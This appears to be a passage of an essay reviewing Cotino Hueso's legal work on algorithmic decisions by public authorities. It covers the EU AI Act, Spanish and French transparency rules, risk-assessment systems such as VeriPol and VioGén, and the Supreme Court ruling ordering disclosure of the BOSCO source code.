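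He also wants experimental law, which legislators evaluate and update in successive versions, like software. One form is the regulatory sandbox, in which companies test a product under supervision and within limits. A sandbox allows a trial before anyone has proved that the product is safe, so it could conflict with precaution unless the possible harm is small and reversible. For example, a lender could test a new credit score on old applications without refusing anybody.

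Cotino recognizes that programmers may mistranslate legal rules into code, and that neither they nor private companies have a democratic mandate to make law. He also recognizes that AI companies may capture the regulator, as may the older industries they threaten, and that a corporate code of ethics can be a way of restricting competition. He does not explain how to prevent any of this while giving industry the large part in writing the rules that he thinks AI requires.

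Cotino also supports using AI to check AI. The idea comes from Amitai and Oren Etzioni, who argued that human inspectors and judges could not keep up without "AI guardians". Cotino agrees, but asks who would control the controller. The Etzionis proposed an off switch, which stops a system once somebody has noticed a problem but doesn't help if the guardian misses the same errors as the system it checks.

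### From a checklist to the AI Act

Cotino had more specific hopes for the EU expert group's 2019 checklist, which listed 147 questions (up from 82 in the draft) for developers to ask about any AI project. The checklist was not law, but he expected clients and authorities would largely come to demand it, much as the GDPR requires impact assessments.

He was right that voluntary questions would give way to requirements, but the EU did not simply make the checklist compulsory. Most duties in the AI Act of 2024 concern "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness or select job applicants. Their providers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Public bodies and lenders, among others, must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use certain systems. A company that breaks the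 main rules for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act also covers some decisions that Article 22 does not. Under its Article 86, people can ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, even if the decision is not solely automated. Someone refused a loan could therefore ask for an explanation even if a clerk had truly reconsidered the application. Each member state must also provide at least one regulatory sandbox, and Spain had already created one by royal decree in 2023.

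The timetable has changed more than the duties. The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since 2 February 2025, and most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Lenders can find the date in force in the consolidated text of the Act.

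## What did he ask of public authorities, and who should be able to inspect an algorithm?

Cotino asks more of public authorities than of a business such as a bank, which has some freedom to choose its customers. A public authority needs a legal basis for what it does and may have to defend its reasons in court. In his 2019 chapter in Bauzá Reilly's volume, he wants authorities to approve and verify a system before they rely on it, and to examine closely how programmers have translated legal rules into code. The people affected must still receive reasons and be able to contest the decision and bring evidence against it.

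He would vary the safeguards depending on the system and the decision. Deterministic programs cause fewer legal problems than systems that keep learning, because the authority can more easily give reasons for the result.

Automation is fairly safe when the law allows only one correct answer, as with most pension calculations, and administrations have used it for decades in such cases. When the law leaves officials a real choice, Cotino also wants firmer assurance that a human makes it, and more ways to review what the machine did. Boix Palop (2026), in *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos*, expects AI to bring its greatest gains in these discretionary decisions, so the pressure to automate them will probably grow.

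Cotino also asks whether the system decides or only advises, which can determine whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies. The distinction exposes a gap in Spanish administrative law.

### The gap in article 41

Article 41 of Law 40/2015 applies only to administrative acts that an authority carries out entirely by electronic means, without direct intervention by a public employee. For these acts, the authority must name the body responsible for the system's specifications, programming, maintenance, supervision and quality control and, where appropriate, for auditing its source code.

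Most of the public uses of AI that Cotino knew of left the decision to a human, at least formally, so these duties did not apply. Article 22 does not count a person's automatic approval as a human decision. Article 41 has no such test, so an authority could argue that a single click by an official is enough to avoid it.

Even where the duties apply, they require little. Boix Palop calls them minimum requirements and thinks Spanish law has gone backwards, because one could read the 1992 administrative procedure law as requiring authorities to approve the programs they used and publish the programs' characteristics.

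Cotino proposes arranging officials' work so that they find it easier not to follow the algorithm automatically. He doesn't say how, but an authority could, for instance, have officials record a provisional view before they see the system's proposal.

He cites two Spanish police systems that show why advice needs safeguards. VeriPol estimated the probability that a crime report was false. The National Police presented it in 2018 and said it could detect false reports of violent robbery with more than 90% accuracy. If 100 of every 1,000 reports were false and the system were right 90% of the time about both kinds, it would flag 90 false reports and 90 genuine ones, so half the people under suspicion would be telling the truth.

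The police stopped using VeriPol in October 2024, according to *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol* (2025) by Civio, a Spanish foundation that campaigns for public transparency. The Interior Ministry told Civio that VeriPol's results were not valid in judicial proceedings.

VioGén assesses the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. It is still in use, and the ministry introduced a new version, VioGén 2, in 2025. Cotino wrote in 2019 that the system "ends up determining" decisions on pre-trial detention. Boix Palop similarly claims that police, judges and administrators adjust the risk level upwards but never downwards. Neither gives figures. If Boix Palop is right, the system sets a minimum level of risk and people decide only whether to exceed it. That may be sensible when the danger is murder, but it gives the system much more than an advisory role.

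### Could using AI become a duty?

Cotino bases his forecast that authorities may have to use AI on American litigation, where lawyers use software to find relevant documents among millions. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), a federal court in New York allowed this because human searches were even less accurate. In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), the court treated the right to use such software as settled law. In *Hyles v. New York City* (2016), the court wanted the city to use it but held that it could not force the city to.

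Cotino concludes that courts were close to requiring the technology. But the same magistrate judge, Andrew Peck, wrote all three rulings, so they are weak evidence of a general trend. They also concern how a party searches its own files, where mistakes are easier to correct than a wrongly refused benefit.

Cotino Hueso expects that officials will have to justify departing from the system's proposal. An authority could avoid favouring the machine by also requiring them to give reasons when they follow it.

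### Is an algorithm an administrative act or a regulation?

An administrative act normally settles a particular matter, such as one family's grant. A regulation lays down general rules for future cases, so the authority must follow a special procedure to make it and then publish it. Cotino thinks lawyers may come to regard an AI system as a new source of law, at least so that the guarantees for making rules apply to it. He then turns to an Italian court that had instead classed an algorithm as an administrative act.

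On 22 March 2017, the regional administrative court of Lazio ruled on access to a program that assigned teachers to schools. It held that the software was itself an administrative act, because the authority expressed its will through it and it created, changed or ended people's legal positions. The court also noted that neither officials nor the people affected could usually read the programming language, and that a private company had typically written the program. Classifying the software as an administrative act gave people the guarantees that apply to such acts, including deeper access to how it worked.

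Australia's social security law has a simpler rule, which treats a decision by a computer program as a decision by the responsible Secretary. Cotino thinks this may be too simple. Under the rule, a claimant knows whom to challenge but learns nothing about the program.

In Spain, Boix Palop has argued since 2020 that algorithms do the work of regulations. His argument, as he restates it in 2026, runs as follows:

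1. What makes something a legal rule is its function, whatever form it takes.
2. An algorithm that fixes the basis or the outcome of future decisions performs the function of a regulation.
3. It therefore needs equivalent guarantees, including publication and a proper procedure for approving it.

He accepts that lawyers must adapt these guarantees to machine learning. Publishing the code of a learning system may explain little, so he would also require information about the training data and technical parameters. He admits that most Spanish scholars have rejected his view.

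The best-known critic is Alejandro Huergo Lora, a professor of administrative law at the University of Oviedo. In *El uso de algoritmos y su impacto en los datos personales* (2021), he argued that a program that applies fixed rules only translates the law, as a tax calculator or an official's spreadsheet does, and that only the law itself has legal force. If the program gets the law wrong, a court must declare the result unlawful, wherever the mistake arose. On this view, people need the public authority to follow the law even when the program doesn't, and they don't need the code.

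Huergo Lora concedes that this can fail in practice. Officials may have to use a faulty program, or may find it too convenient to question, so that they in effect follow the algorithm rather than the law. Boix Palop worries about this situation. One person's successful appeal need not change the program, and the next applicant may get the same wrong answer.

The translation argument is also weaker for systems that learn. As Huergo Lora himself explains, the criteria in COMPAS, an American program that predicts reoffending, come from past data and not from any legal rule. That leaves no legal text to check the translation against. Such software supplies general criteria that the legislature never wrote, which makes it look more like a regulation.

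Italy's Council of State moved some way in that direction in April 2019, in another case about teacher transfers. It described the technical rule governing an algorithm as a general administrative rule made by people. Cotino does not discuss that ruling.

### Three French conditions and American due process

Cotino found a more practical model in France, where the question was what an authority must do when it uses an algorithm. He lists three conditions from the Constitutional Council's decision of 12 June 2018:

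- The authority must state that it based the decision on an algorithm and explain the algorithm's main characteristics on request.
- The person must be able to appeal to the administration.
- The authority may not rely on an algorithm alone if it processes sensitive data.

He describes these as conditions for the "mere use" of an algorithm, but the French phrase, *seul recours*, means relying on the algorithm alone. He also omits the Council's holding that an authority may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation. That holding bears directly on his distinction between fixed and learning systems.

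The French rules on explanation go further. On request, an authority must disclose how and to what extent the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it processed and where they came from, and which parameters and weights it applied to that person. This duty applies even if an official also considered the case, whereas under article 41 an official's signature can remove it. French authorities must also publish the rules behind their main algorithms online.

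Cotino takes the idea of "data due process" from the United States, drawing on the legal scholars Danielle Citron, Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz. The person affected should learn what the algorithm predicted, from which data and by what method, and should be able to have the data audited. The system should keep an audit trail, a record from which a specialist can reconstruct what it did. Cotino also wants to strengthen people's rights to obtain and present evidence, because it is hard to prove a machine wrong and judges tend to defer to an authority's technical explanations.

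American courts normally decide how much procedure a person is due by weighing the interests at stake, the risk of error and the cost of more safeguards. Citron argues that when a system is automated, courts must also count the thousands or millions of future decisions that will repeat the same error.

To take an invented example, if an audit costs €100,000, no court is likely to order one over a single €400 benefit. But if the program handles 500,000 applications a year and wrongly refuses 1% of them, 5,000 people together lose €2 million a year, twenty times the price of the audit. Cotino adds that uncorrected errors may become training data for later systems, which makes delay more harmful.

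### Who may see the code?

Cotino uses "algorithmic transparency" to mean access to a system's workings and results, as well as explanation, traceability and auditing. No single Spanish law granted all of this in 2019, so he combines several legal grounds to support it.

| Legal ground | Where it applies | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic accountability | Mainly public uses | Checking the programmers and junior officials who turn law into code |
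| Access to public information | Public uses | Obtaining programs, algorithms and records of automated activity |
| Data protection | Public and private uses | Learning how a system uses one's data |
| Equality and accuracy | Public and private uses | Finding errors and discrimination |
| Reasons and due process | Public uses | Checking that a decision is lawful and appealing against it |

The different grounds for disclosure justify different amounts of it. Cotino expects more disclosure for public uses than for private ones, and would distinguish between the general public, specialists and the people affected. He also remarks that what matters is whether a decision has adequate legal reasons, not what passes through the judge's or official's head. A sceptic can use that remark against him, because an authority might give adequate reasons without disclosing any code.

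In his examples, people with more at stake don't always learn more about the algorithm. In 2016, Catalonia's access to information commission considered a program that picked members of examination boards from among the teachers who had applied. It ruled that the source code was public information. Disclosure did not appear to endanger public security, and there was a public and private interest in checking that the program treated all candidates equally.

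In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence because the judge had considered a COMPAS score whose calculation the company kept secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court found no violation of due process. Cotino criticises the court for accepting information that amounted to little more than a user manual. He also says the score led to a longer sentence, whereas the court held that it had not been decisive. The court did require warnings to judges about the tool's limits, including the secrecy of its calculations.

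So Catalans could inspect the program that chose examiners, but Loomis could not inspect COMPAS, the program that rated him a danger. The Catalan claim was based on a right to public information, while Loomis relied on due process. Unlike the Catalan administration, which owned its program, the maker of COMPAS also had competitors to fear.

Cotino attributes ruling 1508951/5-2 of 10 March 2016, on the source code of the income tax calculator, to the French commission on access to administrative documents, but it came from the Paris administrative court. The commission had given a favourable opinion the year before, but its opinions do not bind the authorities, so the ruling carries more weight than Cotino's attribution implies. The court also rejected a common excuse for refusing access, holding that each version of a program is a finished document even if the software keeps changing.

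### BOSCO

Spain's Supreme Court addressed the same question in September 2025, in a case about BOSCO, the program that decides who qualifies for the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills for vulnerable households. The supplier enters the applicant's details, and the program returns a yes or no without reasons. Civio first demanded the code in 2018 (Civio, 2025). According to Boix Palop, it had found that BOSCO was refusing certain widows and large families who met the legal requirements.

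The ministry refused, and Spain's Transparency Council upheld the refusal on grounds of intellectual property. The lower courts also cited public security, relying on a general warning from the state's cryptology centre about cyberattacks. The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) reversed these decisions and ordered the government to hand over the source code.

They classed BOSCO's work as an automated act under article 41. The program did not give reasons for a refusal. Those reasons lay in the parameters written into its code, so people needed the code to check them against the law. This also answers the objection about what goes on in an official's head, because an official can write down reasons separately, which BOSCO did not do.

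The state held intellectual property in BOSCO, but the court gave it little weight because the state was administering a social right, not selling a product. The court also required proof of a specific security risk and observed that public scrutiny can help people find and fix weaknesses.

Civio had argued that the program was in substance a regulation and therefore had no copyright, since Spanish law excludes regulations from protection. The judges did not call it a regulation, which Boix Palop regrets as a missed opportunity. According to Boix Palop, Huergo Lora thinks the judgment attracted a lot of attention but achieved little, because it depended on Civio's reputation and on the state's ownership of the software. Boix Palop replies that anyone may request public information without showing a special interest. He seems right about Civio's reputation, but public ownership clearly did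 matter, and the next authority may have bought its program from a company that objects to disclosure. Tahirí Moreno (2025), in *La transparencia algorítmica en la Administración Pública*, sees nothing new in how the court weighed the interests, yet still regards the case as a precedent that others should follow.

BOSCO is a difficult case for Cotino's scheme. It was deterministic, and the law left no discretion, so on both counts it belonged among the systems he considered least troublesome. Its rules were simple enough for people to check in principle, but for years nobody outside the administration could see them.

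### Trade secrets and the supervisors

For private software, Cotino proposes inspection by courts and independent authorities rather than by the public. At a minimum, they should have strong powers to examine the algorithms, their logic and their data, while the company keeps its secrets from competitors. He gives data protection and transparency authorities a leading role. They would need highly qualified staff, and rules to stop those staff from moving straight to the companies they had supervised.

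He also finds an example in Brazil's 2018 data protection law, which lets the national authority audit a system for discrimination if a company withholds information as a commercial secret. Public bodies could avoid some of these disputes through their contracts, and Cotino mentions a possible duty to buy open-source systems. He warns that a public body that buys only a system's results may have no algorithm to disclose.

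American courts had disagreed about how much secrecy to allow. In *State v. Andrews* (2016), a Maryland court held that police could not use a confidentiality agreement with the FBI to hide how a phone-tracking device worked. Pennsylvania courts let a company withhold the code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA. Cotino attributes the Pennsylvania rulings to the scientific consensus behind the method, which predictive AI lacked. But a program can contain errors even if its method is sound. In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court held that a defendant could have TrueAllele's code examined under a protective order, which limits who may see the code and what they may reveal.

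European law has since moved towards Cotino's position, notably in the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling on claimed trade secrets. A study for the Spanish trade union confederation CCOO concludes that a company cannot decide for itself how much to disclose. Under the AI Act, supervisors may demand the source code of a high-risk system if they need it to check compliance and other tests have proved insufficient.

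Confidential inspection protects secrets well, but the person affected has to trust the inspector. The BOSCO case gives reasons for both doubt and trust. The Transparency Council accepted the claim of intellectual property, whereas the Data Protection Agency found in November 2024 that BOSCO breached Article 22, three months before Cotino became the agency's president. Confidential inspection is probably the best compromise for commercial software. There is much less reason to keep the public from inspecting a program that the state owns and uses to apply public rules.

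Cotino expected existing regulators to acquire powers over AI, and that has happened only in part. Spain created the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA) in 2023, and the government's draft law of March 2025 would make it the general supervisor. The draft would assign some systems to existing bodies: biometrics and border control to the Data Protection Agency, the courts' systems to the General Council of the Judiciary, systems affecting elections to the Central Electoral Board, and uses in the financial sector to financial regulators.

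Some public systems may not be covered by this arrangement. The AI Act's definition excludes programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so a system like BOSCO probably falls outside it. Boix Palop adds that authorities can avoid the high-risk rules by presenting a system as mere support. He also cites a 2024 study that found the Act inapplicable to the versions of VioGén and RisCanvi then in use. RisCanvi assesses the risk that Catalan prisoners will reoffend. The finding may not hold for VioGén 2, which was introduced later.
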